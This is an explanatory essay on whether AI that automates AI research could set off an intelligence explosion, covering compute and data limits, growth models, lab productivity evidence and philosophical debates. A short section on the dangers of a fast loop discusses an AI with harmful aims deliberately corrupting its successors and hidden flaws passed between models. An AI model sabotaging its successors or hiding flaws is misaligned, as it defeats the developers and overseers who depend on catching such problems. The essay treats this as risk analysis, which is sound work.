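There is probably enough text for that. *Will We Run Out of Data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimates that people have put about 300 trillion usable tokens online, and that developers would use them all between 2026 and 2032. The following hundredfold increase would need 1,400 trillion. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that a model can read the same text about four times with almost no loss of benefit, which stretches the supply to 1,200 trillion, still too little. Sutskever called data the fossil fuel of AI for this reason. Text written by models may fill the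 gap, most reliably where a program can check it.

Calculating from power gives a similar answer. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* predicted that the first one-gigawatt campuses for a single AI company would be ready in 2026. At about two kilowatts per chip, including cooling, a gigawatt runs half a million of Nvidia's GB200-generation chips. At 40% of their rated speed, they would perform about 4 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days, so the next hundredfold increase would take the whole campus about four and a half months. The one after that would take a hundred such campuses, which would draw about a fifth of average US electricity use.

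At its current growth rate, spending on computing will soon reach a limit. According to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Four more years of fourfold growth would bring its annual spending to about $10 trillion, roughly a third of the American economy. OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year, so it would reach a limit later.

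These estimates leave room for one more hundredfold increase on Hoffmann's recipe, but not two. That would be a tight limit if progress came only from larger training runs, but lately much of it has not. McCandlish, who worked with Kaplan on the 2020 scaling laws and is also at Anthropic now, disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). The figure includes reinforcement learning, though a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that the largest Claude models may still have used more. Most of the company's new models therefore needed less than twice the computing of the 700-billion-parameter model in the example, and a small fraction of what a gigawatt campus can supply.

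McCandlish attributed many of the recent gains to better algorithms. Anson Ho and colleagues had estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that such improvements halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, developers get the equivalent of a hundredfold increase in computing in about four and a half years without adding hardware. McCandlish expects algorithms to improve faster as AI takes over more of the research on them, even if training runs hardly grow.

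## Can AI speed up AI research enough to run away?

AI that improves algorithms could start the loop behind Good's intelligence explosion. The loop runs away only if the help from each new model grows faster than the difficulty of finding the next improvement. If the help grows more slowly, AI may still do research much faster than people could, but each doubling of its ability will take longer than the one before.

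### Fast loops and slow loops

AI can improve its successors in several ways, and a round of improvement takes much longer in some than in others. The times for the surrounding program, pretraining and chip-making machines come from Ord, and the other times are rough estimates.

| What AI improves | What the next round gains | Length of a round |
|---|---|---|
| The program around a model | The same model works better as an agent | seconds |
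| Code for training and running models | The same chips do more work | hours to weeks |
| Training data and practice tasks | Further training teaches the model more | weeks to months |
| Pretraining methods | The next model is cheaper or more capable | months |
| Chip designs | Each new chip does more | a year or more |
| Machines that make chips | Factories can make better chips | up to decades |

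The slow loops may be better able to keep accelerating. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that a loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production, which is among the slowest loops. One likely reason for this order is that a company can build a second chip factory without a new idea, whereas better software always needs one.

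These loops need only a system that proposes changes and a way to tell which ones help, not a machine that resembles a human mind. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, for instance, has a language model suggest changes to a program, scores each version automatically and builds on the best ones. The model can speed up its successor's training this way even if it can't explain why the winning version is faster. At least where changes can be scored automatically, this weakens the argument that a fitted model can't start an intelligence explosion because it doesn't think as people do.

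### How much progress does more research buy?

To judge whether research gains can outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, economists estimate how much progress extra research has produced in the past. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reviews the methods. It focuses on the ratio λ/β from Jones's equation, where λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When research effort grows steadily, technology eventually grows λ/β times as fast. If AI does the research needed to improve AI, a ratio above 1 means that doubling the number of AI researchers eventually more than doubles AI's efficiency, which makes more than twice as many AI researchers available.

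These economists call the ratio r, but it is not the exponent r in the growth equation dA/dt = kA^r. For fully automated research on a fixed stock of chips, the conversion is

exponent = 1 + λ − β = 1 + λ(1 − 1/ratio)

The exponent is above 1 exactly when the ratio is, so either one shows whether growth runs away. The same ratio can mean different speeds, though, depending on λ. A ratio of 1.2 corresponds to an exponent of 1.12 if λ is 0.7, but only 1.05 if λ is 0.3.

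The longest data series that Erdil and colleagues analysed covers the American economy from 1948 to 2014. Productivity grew by 1.41% a year and the number of researchers by 5.15%, which gives a ratio of about 0.27. A more careful statistical fit gave 0.25, with a standard error of 0.06. Both estimates are far below 1, but they describe a whole economy rather than AI software.

Such estimates are hard to make. In the same data, productivity and the number of researchers both rose so steadily that their correlation was 0.974. For separating λ from β, 67 years of data held only about as much information as three independent observations. When Erdil and colleagues repeated the fit on 100 random resamplings of the data, six gave a negative λ, which would mean that adding researchers slowed progress. They concluded that the data are only weak evidence that this measure of research affected productivity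 at all.

Estimates for AI software are higher and even less certain. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, with ranges that include values above and below 1. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. In a companion paper that year, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central ratio of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6, based partly on judgement.

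Much of the uncertainty comes from deciding what to count as research. Suppose that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given result every eight months. If the number of researchers grows by 50% a year, the ratio is 2.6, but if it triples every year, the ratio is 0.95. Erdil and colleagues warn that in a young field, a narrow count of the people at the leading projects can grow far faster than a broad count of everyone working on the problem. Which count is used can therefore determine whether the estimate implies an explosion.

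### One case above the threshold and one below

Suppose AI does all the research, λ is 0.7, and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. With Davidson and Houlden's central ratio of 1.2, β is 0.58 and each doubling takes 8% less time than the one before, so the tenth takes less than three months. If the ratio is 0.8 instead, β is 0.875 and each doubling takes 13% longer than the one before, so the tenth takes a year and a half.

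| Ratio λ/β | Growth exponent r | Thousandfold increase | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.05 | 676 years | never |
| 0.8 | 0.83 | 9.2 years | never |
| 1.2 | 1.12 | 3.6 years | 6.4 years |
| 3.6 | 1.51 | 1.6 years | 1.7 years |

Davidson and Houlden's range therefore allows a thousandfold increase to take anywhere from under two years to centuries, which is too wide to date a singularity. The table also shows that progress would continue below the threshold. With a ratio of 0.8, automated researchers would need nine years for all ten doublings if the first took six months. A fixed staff with the same start would need about 257 years, because nothing would offset the growing difficulty.

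Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extended this kind of model to several research sectors. Their model has a technological loop, in which progress in one sector speeds up research in others, and an economic loop, in which higher output funds more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together are stronger than the diminishing returns. In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors produced a singularity within six years.

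That result shows that software doesn't have to pass the threshold on its own. It is weaker as a forecast because it assumes that AI has already automated all software research. Ord's point about generation times also applies, since a model that reaches infinity with instantaneous feedback can't do so if each round has a minimum length.

### Can more researchers replace experiments?

The simple model behind the worked cases assumes that research needs only labour. But new ideas in AI usually have to be tested, which takes computing power. A million copies of an AI researcher that share one data centre may spend most of their time waiting for results. Erdil and colleagues point out that laboratories' computing power for experiments grew along with their staff, so past estimates that count only staff may credit researchers with progress that came from the added computing power.

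A production function, which economists use to describe how inputs combine, shows what is at stake. Let L be research labour, C the computing power for experiments and S the resulting research effort. If the two inputs have equal weight,

S = (½L^((σ−1)/σ) + ½C^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is 0, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of L × C. The table shows how research effort changes if labour grows while computing power stays the same. All three quantities start at 1.

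| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | no limit |

If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling. Near that ceiling, better AI adds almost nothing to the effort while ideas keep getting harder to find, so the growth exponent falls towards 1 − β and growth cannot run away. If σ is exactly 1, a runaway is possible but harder, because effort grows only as the square root of labour. The exponent becomes 1 + λ/2 − β, so λ/β has to be above 2 instead of 1, and the central estimate of 1.2 would be too low.

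One reply is that better algorithms also let a laboratory run more experiments with the same computing power. If a new method halves the computing needed to train a model of a given ability, the laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. Useful computing power then rises along with labour. If both rise in the same proportion, so does research effort, whatever the value of σ.

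This reply works only if small experiments remain informative. If a laboratory has to test its ideas on models near the size of its largest one, better algorithms don't let it run more tests, because it uses the computing power they save to train a larger model. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu found that the answer depends on this assumption. They fitted production functions to data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. In their baseline version, labour and computing power could readily replace each other. When they allowed for the growing size of leading models, the two were complements (σ below 1).

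Better researchers may also need fewer experiments. They can choose more informative ones, find mistakes in the code before a run starts and stop a hopeless run early. A researcher who needs a tenth as many runs has in effect ten times the computing power. This could make a large difference once, but the previous worked cases would need the savings to keep growing, and the number of experiments can't fall below zero.

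Even with unlimited chips, research would take time because some work has to happen in order. A researcher often can't design the second experiment before seeing the result of the first. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* discusses this limit, which corresponds to a low λ in Jones's equation. A thousandfold increase in the number of researchers makes progress 126 times faster if λ is 0.7, but only eight times faster if λ is 0.3. Making each AI researcher think faster would help more than adding copies, but experiments would still take as long as before.

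Limited computing power is thus the best reason to doubt that software could run away on its own, but a much weaker reason to doubt a large speed-up. Davidson and colleagues also found that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if task automation advances fast enough. Over several years, a laboratory with better AI could earn money, buy more chips and help design better ones, but each round of that loop takes a long time.

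### What AI has already improved

AI has been making small contributions to its own development for some years. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had made one important part of Gemini's training code 23% faster, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%. The overall saving was smaller because that part took up only about a twentieth of the training time. AlphaEvolve had also simplified a circuit for a future Google AI chip.

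*An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes another case from January 2026, in which an AI system called TTT-Discover rewrote a small program that runs on graphics chips as part of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Its version was more than 15% better than the best human ones. The engineers who had set the task thought it used a strategy similar to that of the best human programmers but executed it better.

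The same essay discusses a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. AI had helped with four recent improvements. Earlier, human researchers had contributed Muon, a new way of adjusting a model's weights, which cut the training time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. Muon came from original research on the mathematics of training, whereas TTT-Discover mostly carried out a known strategy better. Improvements like TTT-Discover's could sustain an explosion for a while, but they would run out sooner if nobody supplied new methods to refine.

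Anthropic runs a similar test on every model it releases, asking the model to make code for training a small AI system run as fast as possible without changing the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Favaro and Clark caution that such figures depend on how much room for improvement the original code leaves, so nobody should expect a real training run to become 52 times as fast.

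### How much faster are the laboratories?

Anthropic also reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to its main codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer contributed eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the amount of code and not its value.

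The company also surveyed 130 members of its research teams in March. The median respondent estimated that with Mythos Preview they produced about four times as much as they would have without any AI. Anthropic suspects that the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because of METR's research on how badly people judge AI's effect on their own output.

In 2025 METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. The programmers expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they believed it had saved 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. The tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown is a poor guide to 2026, but the trial is still a good reason to check people's estimates of their own speed.

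Trials of this kind are also getting harder to run. When METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, many programmers didn't want to work without AI, and some held back the tasks they most wanted to use it for, so the remaining tasks were probably ones where AI helped less. This leaves no good controlled measurement of the speed-up inside a leading laboratory.

Other companies have published less. In July 2026 OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model, Luna, and had saved its researchers several weeks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI's 81-page technical report on the models doesn't mention this. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, Google wrote in its documentation for Gemini 4 Argon that the model has not reached the company's warning levels for automating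 or accelerating AI research.

Even a true fourfold gain in each person's output would not make AI progress four times as fast. Some of the extra work is worth less than what people were already doing, and some steps don't get faster. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the limit that those steps put on the overall speedup. If AI does 90% of the work ten times as fast and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole process becomes 5.3 times as fast. Even if AI does its 90% instantly, the process becomes only ten times as fast.

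Anthropic has already met this problem in code review, where people couldn't keep up with the code that Claude wrote. Claude now also checks every proposed change. Anthropic tested this reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the mistakes behind past failures of the claude.ai website. Clark (2026) similarly observed in *Automating AI Research* that people increasingly use AI to write tests for code and to check it. Each bottleneck that AI takes over raises the limit that Amdahl's law sets on the speed-up, so the eventual speed-up depends on which work people still have to do.

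### Research with a score and research without one

Anthropic thinks that what remains is mostly judgement about which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. When people settle these questions beforehand, AI can already do very well. In April 2026, the company had a team of Claude agents work on an open problem in AI safety, how well a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The stronger model would score 0% if it only matched its weak supervisor and 100% if it matched a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

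The agents devised every experiment in that project themselves, but people had chosen the problem and built the scoring system, and the winning method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. The result is strong evidence that AI can search for good methods when a program can score them, but much weaker evidence that AI could decide what a laboratory should work on next.

Kirgis and colleagues used reviews instead of a score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, gave each to an AI agent and asked researchers who had written those papers to review what the agent wrote. One question was how a language model's personality traits are organised and controlled. The other was how to detect when a table of data no longer resembles the data a model was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to run the model and extra money for experiments.

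The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, fixed rented computers that kept crashing and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only for a few practical matters, such as a bug in the surrounding software. Of the team's 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand, nine had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

However, the papers were poor, and reviewers clearly rejected both, scoring one 2 and the other 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had started with sensible ideas, similar to those in the original papers, but dropped them after small and unconvincing tests. The agent with the personality question had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried six approaches within 14 hours, failed with all of them and spent much of the remaining time on a paper arguing that no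 such method could work, a conclusion the reviewer called "a huge leap".

The agents also made poor use of criticism. They could send drafts to other AI systems for review, and these systems found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding qualifications and making smaller claims, but never started over. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues gave the second question to GPT-5.6 Sol with different software, it spent its money too quickly, running out in just over two days, and its paper had many of the same weaknesses.

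Two questions are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They had also spent months on their own answers, which may have made them less open to others. Some of the lead researchers acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. But the papers' main faults don't depend on a reviewer's taste, since both exceeded the conference's page limit and drew broad conclusions from narrow tests. The study shows that these agents lacked good judgement despite their good engineering. It can't show how much judgement AI progress requires, or whether later models have more.

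### Does progress need better judgement?

Favaro and Clark answer the first of these questions with an argument from history. Ideas that change the whole field, such as the transformer (the network design behind today's language models), come years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and AI does this kind of work well. Even if people still chose the direction, each could direct far more work than before.

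That is better evidence for a large speed-up than for a runaway. If choosing research directions is 5% of the work and people keep doing it at their old speed, Amdahl's law limits the overall speed-up to a factor of 20. The limit disappears only if AI takes over choosing directions too. That choice may also matter more than its share of the hours suggests, because a badly chosen project wastes all the automated work that follows.

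There are early signs that models' judgement is improving. Anthropic picked 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged the answers. In November 2025, the best model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time. By April 2026, the figure was 64%. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

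Reviewing may be easier to automate than research. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if AI could reliably tell good research from bad, developers could use its judgments as rewards in reinforcement learning, and agents might then improve quickly at open-ended work. Their AI reviewers repeatedly rejected the agents' drafts, but this doesn't show that the reviewers can tell good research from bad, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. A useful next experiment would be to test such reviewers on good papers as well as bad ones, because a dependable reviewer would remove much of the difference between research with a score and research without one.

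### The dangers of a finite explosion

A feedback loop could be dangerous long before anyone knew whether it was a runaway. Suppose AI's capability doubles every six months and outside experts need three months to test a new model. When they finish, the best AI is about 1.4 times as capable as the one they tested. If AI made research ten times as fast, capability would double every 18 days. That growth would still be only exponential, but by the end of the test the best AI would be 32 times as capable as the model the experts had tested.

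The same arithmetic applies to a company's lead over its rivals. If the lead is six months, the company's AI is twice as capable as theirs at the slower pace and about a thousand times as capable at the faster one. Ord lists this among the dangers of self-improving AI because one company or country becomes more likely to end up far ahead of everyone else. He also expects the work that makes AI more capable to speed up more than the work that makes it safe. Some safety research can be automated, but a company's deliberations and a society's response to new technology involve people, who can't think ten times as fast.

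Larger jumps between models would remove another protection. At present, people can learn from the harm that a moderately capable model does before a much more capable one arrives. With a fast loop, there might be no such model, or it might be in use for only a few weeks.

Mistakes could also pass from one model to the next. Ord warns that a single AI with harmful aims could deliberately corrupt all its successors, and Anthropic worries that today's rare cases of bad behaviour could become more common and harder to understand as models build other models. Suppose each new model has a 2% chance of acquiring a hidden flaw that all later ones inherit. The chance that the latest model has such a flaw is then about 10% after five models and 64% after 50. A faster loop produces more models each year, so this chance rises faster even if no single step becomes riskier.

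Ord suggests restrictions including monthly limits on capability gains and compulsory pauses at certain levels. Anthropic says it would slow down or pause if other leading developers did the same and everyone could verify it. But a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and a developer who secretly carried on could take the lead. A fast loop would increase the temptation to cheat. At ten times today's pace, one month of secret research would bring as much progress as ten months does now.

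## What does each side assume about intelligence?

The growth models treat AI's capability as a single number, but people who argue about a singularity often mean different quantities by it. Hutter mentions a collection of more than 70 definitions of intelligence from philosophy, psychology and AI research. Four ideas of intelligence matter most here, and they differ on whether it can rise without limit and whether a fitted model could have it.

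### Four ideas of intelligence

In 2007 Hutter and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They score an agent π by the formula

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

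The score can't exceed 1. A theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score, but no computer could run it. Hutter accepts that, at face value, this ceiling makes an intelligence explosion impossible. He gives the example of chess, which has a perfect strategy. If perfect play has intelligence I = 1, a program's intelligence can rise steadily towards 1 without exploding. On the scale 1/(1 − I), the same progress goes to infinity, but Hutter finds the original scale more plausible. He doubts that people are near the top of the general scale, though he can't rule it out, so there may be room for a very large increase below the ceiling. A fitted model can score well because the definition covers only what an agent achieves, not how it learned.

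Chollet proposed a different measure of intelligence in 2019. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, summarises it as efficiency at acquiring skills, given what the learner already knows, how much experience it gets and how hard it is to generalise to the new tasks. By this standard, a program that needs millions of games to play chess well is less intelligent than a child who needs a few thousand. On any given task, efficiency has a limit. If 1,024 rules are equally likely and each example supplies one yes-or-no answer, even a perfect learner needs ten examples on average, so a learner that now needs 1,000 can improve at most a hundredfold. The ARC-AGI scores show that fitted models have some ability to acquire skills efficiently, although their training uses far more text than any person could read.

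Pearl holds that intelligence requires a model of cause and effect. Causal knowledge of any one system has a limit, because a complete causal model is enough to answer every causal question about it, but there are always more systems to learn about. A fitted model can acquire causal knowledge from text and experiments, but not from passive data alone.

Forecasters often judge machine intelligence by useful work, as in the survey that asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The share of tasks that machines can do cannot exceed 100%, but machines can keep getting faster and cheaper after reaching it. Fitted models already do a great deal of useful work, so on this view the dispute is about how much work they cannot yet do.

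All four ideas allow machines to become far more capable than people, and none requires anything to become infinite, but they can rank the same system very differently. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* rejects the assumption that all intelligent beings fit on one scale from less to more intelligent. The agents that did all the engineering for a research project and then wrote a poor paper are hard to place on such a scale. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites a long line of work that disputes the concepts of intelligence and generality. An argument for an intelligence explosion therefore has to specify what would grow explosively, or show that the conclusion doesn't depend on it.

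### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) turned Good's short passage into an argument with explicit premises. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI before long.
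2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each step also assumes that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others. A war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to build a successor could stop them.

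Chalmers gives two reasons for the first premise. The brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to copy its workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. And evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce something similar much faster.

The second premise depends on how people build the first AI, because some methods can't easily be extended. Chalmers remarked that better sex doesn't produce more intelligent babies, and a more accurate copy of a brain isn't more intelligent. But programmers can usually improve a program, and he expected that they could improve a learning algorithm too. Walsh disputed that step.

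The explosion in intelligence comes from the third premise, which relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least an equal increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose people build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves. If the thesis is true, that machine can design one at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. If AI++ means 100 times human intelligence, 49 generations are enough to reach it. But if the gain halves with each generation (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), the machines never become more than about 21% more intelligent than humans.

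Chalmers considers diminishing returns of this kind perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. He replies that a 10% gain would probably lead to intellectual breakthroughs, making the next gain much larger than 10%. His example is Alan Turing, a founder of computer science. A relatively small advantage in design ability over the average person allowed Turing to design a computer, while the average person designs nothing of importance.

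He also gives a version that doesn't mention intelligence. It needs an ability G that makes its holder better at building systems with more of G, and an ability H that people care about, which rises when G rises enough. G might be programming and H some kind of scientific reasoning. This answers critics who deny that intelligence is one thing, but whether G and H are linked in this way becomes an empirical question. If programming improves quickly while judgement about research improves slowly, the explosion might be confined to programming.

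The argument does not imply any particular year. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, and he thought the most likely obstacle was that people or machines would choose not to continue.

### Thorstad's objections to the growth claims

Thorstad grants that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that machines may approach the human level. But he denies that there is good evidence for the long period of accelerating growth that would take machines orders of magnitude beyond that level. He considers the prediction of such growth an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence.

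An acceleration in economic growth would be less extraordinary than it sounds, because it has happened before. Hutter quotes the economist Robin Hanson's estimates that the world economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years once farming began, and every 15 years in the industrial era. These two jumps show that growth can become many times faster, though they don't make a third jump likely. They are poor precedents for runaway growth, because in Hanson's account each led to a new steady rate.

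Thorstad also argues that good ideas get harder to find. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep Moore's law going rose 18-fold. He thinks the difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so it would remain if machines replaced human researchers.

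He is right about that, but the chip figures also support the other side. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold over the same period. If the number of automated researchers had risen in proportion, the workforce would have grown far more than the difficulty, which rose 18-fold. This assumes that labour can replace experiments and factories, which is doubtful for chips.

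Thorstad also expects growth to slow because of bottlenecks, of the kind Amdahl's law describes, and physical limits. The smallest transistors, for example, were already only about ten atoms wide. These are good reasons to expect an explosion to end, but they don't show that it would end near the human level. Chalmers argues that evolution is unlikely to have stopped close to the maximum possible intelligence.

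Thorstad's most original objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing behind it. The number of transistors in the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil, exponential growth in computing brought only linear gains in performance. He invited defenders of the singularity to name a measure that had kept growing exponentially.

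METR's time horizon, which appeared the following year, is a good candidate. It grew about 70,000-fold between GPT-2 and the best models of late 2026. Two of Thorstad's examples, chess and Go, use Elo ratings, a logarithmic scale that makes exponential gains look linear. But this doesn't answer his request for a meaning, because the proportionality thesis is about design ability, and a 70,000-fold longer time horizon doesn't make a model 70,000 times as good at designing its successor.

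Thorstad objects that Chalmers's Turing example is drawn from a single moment, at the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that it confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, and that Turing's success is a reason to think his design ability was far above average. These criticisms are convincing, and the example can't support a claim about dozens of later generations.

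Thorstad finds a similar weakness in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom calculates the rate at which AI improves by dividing the effort put into it by "recalcitrance", the effort that each unit of improvement takes. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence I and recalcitrance stays constant, I grows exponentially. If recalcitrance instead falls as 1/I, I grows at a rate proportional to I² and reaches infinity at a finite date. Bostrom justified the second assumption by supposing that capability had doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that effort had grown enormously, so the history of chips suggests rising recalcitrance.

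In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers had already conceded that he had no knockdown argument and that the case might depend largely on the proportionality thesis. Thorstad shows that neither philosopher established the thesis, but not that it is false over the range that matters. The thesis also doesn't have to hold forever, since with gains of 10% per generation it has to hold for 49 generations.

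### Can a mind explode on its own?

Chollet went further in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that a brain is only one part of an intelligent system, along with a body, a culture and surroundings that present problems to solve. A newborn human brain in an octopus's body might not survive a few days. Children who grow up without human company don't acquire language, and a gifted person born 10,000 years ago had no books or mathematics to learn from. He concluded that improving the brain alone would achieve little, just as speeding up a conveyor belt doesn't speed up the rest of a factory.

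Chollet applied the same reasoning to AI research. He argued that no individual can build a superhuman AI, but that civilisation might, over a long time and with the help of its books, computers and institutions. The resulting machine would be one more contributor to civilisation and couldn't build its own successor alone. Mind Matters (2018) summarises his expectation that intelligence will keep increasing at a linear pace, as he thought science had.

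Yudkowsky answered Chollet in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One dispute was over Chollet's use of the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Chollet had concluded from it that general intelligence doesn't exist.

Yudkowsky's counterexample is a rule for predicting coin flips. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), so after four heads in a row it gives 5/6. Averaged over every possible sequence of flips, the rule does no better than guessing, because tails follows four heads as often as heads does. But if the coin has a fixed bias, the rule's predictions soon approach the true probability, whatever the bias is. A person can also learn patterns that the rule misses, such as strict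 alternation, and so is more general. Our world has patterns, so people who evolved on Earth were able to work on the Moon. In such a world, the theorem doesn't prevent a machine from being more general than a person.

Yudkowsky also pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a relative of AlphaZero, which surpassed all the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries after three days of playing against itself. This refutes the idea that one system can never outdo what a civilisation has accumulated. It is weaker evidence about science, because a computer can play millions of games of Go in three days but can't run millions of drug trials.

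Chollet argued that if brains were the bottleneck, people with exceptional IQs would solve problems far beyond everyone else's reach. Yudkowsky replied that all human brains have nearly the same design, so the differences between them are little evidence of what a different design could do. He thought it was better to compare people with chimpanzees, since even the cleverest chimpanzees don't build rockets. He also cited a chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who chose their moves together online, to show that a thousand brains that communicate slowly may achieve less than one slightly better brain.

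Both men thought that recent science had progressed roughly linearly. Yudkowsky blamed human bureaucracy, which he didn't expect to slow a single unified agent. He also noted that the world economy had grown exponentially despite its bottlenecks.

Chollet's essay argues convincingly that a brain in a jar could not become arbitrarily intelligent by itself, but an AI system doesn't have to be isolated. When critics stressed the importance of the body and culture, Chalmers replied that builders could give a machine both. Current agents already search the literature, write programs, order laboratory tests and work in large teams. Chollet's remaining point is about speed, because some of a machine's surroundings won't get faster when the machine does. Yudkowsky partly agreed, guessing that AI researchers who thought 1,000 times as fast might make progress only 50 times as fast.

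### Faster minds, human levels and hidden explosions

Walsh used the example of a fast-thinking dog to separate speed from intelligence, and Chalmers makes the same distinction. Speed can still matter a great deal once a mind is intelligent enough. Chalmers imagines a being that does in one second what hundreds of gifted scientists did in the five years of the Manhattan Project. If it needed no new experiments, it would have an enormous advantage over people, even if no single thought it had was beyond them.

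Walsh also objects to treating human intelligence as a tipping point. Copernicus showed that the Earth isn't at the centre of the universe, and Darwin showed that people are close relatives of the apes, so he sees no reason to expect machines to start an intelligence explosion just as they pass the human level. The usual reply is that people are the only animals able to design new intelligence, but this assumes that the ability is good enough to start an explosion, which is the point in dispute.

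This counts against forecasts that jump from "human-level AI" to "superintelligence soon after" without further argument, but not against the feedback loop itself. Chalmers accepts that the loop could start with a machine below the human level overall, as long as the machine could improve itself. The threshold would then be skill at AI research. A model might reach it while worse than people at many other things, or fail to reach it while better than people at most of them.

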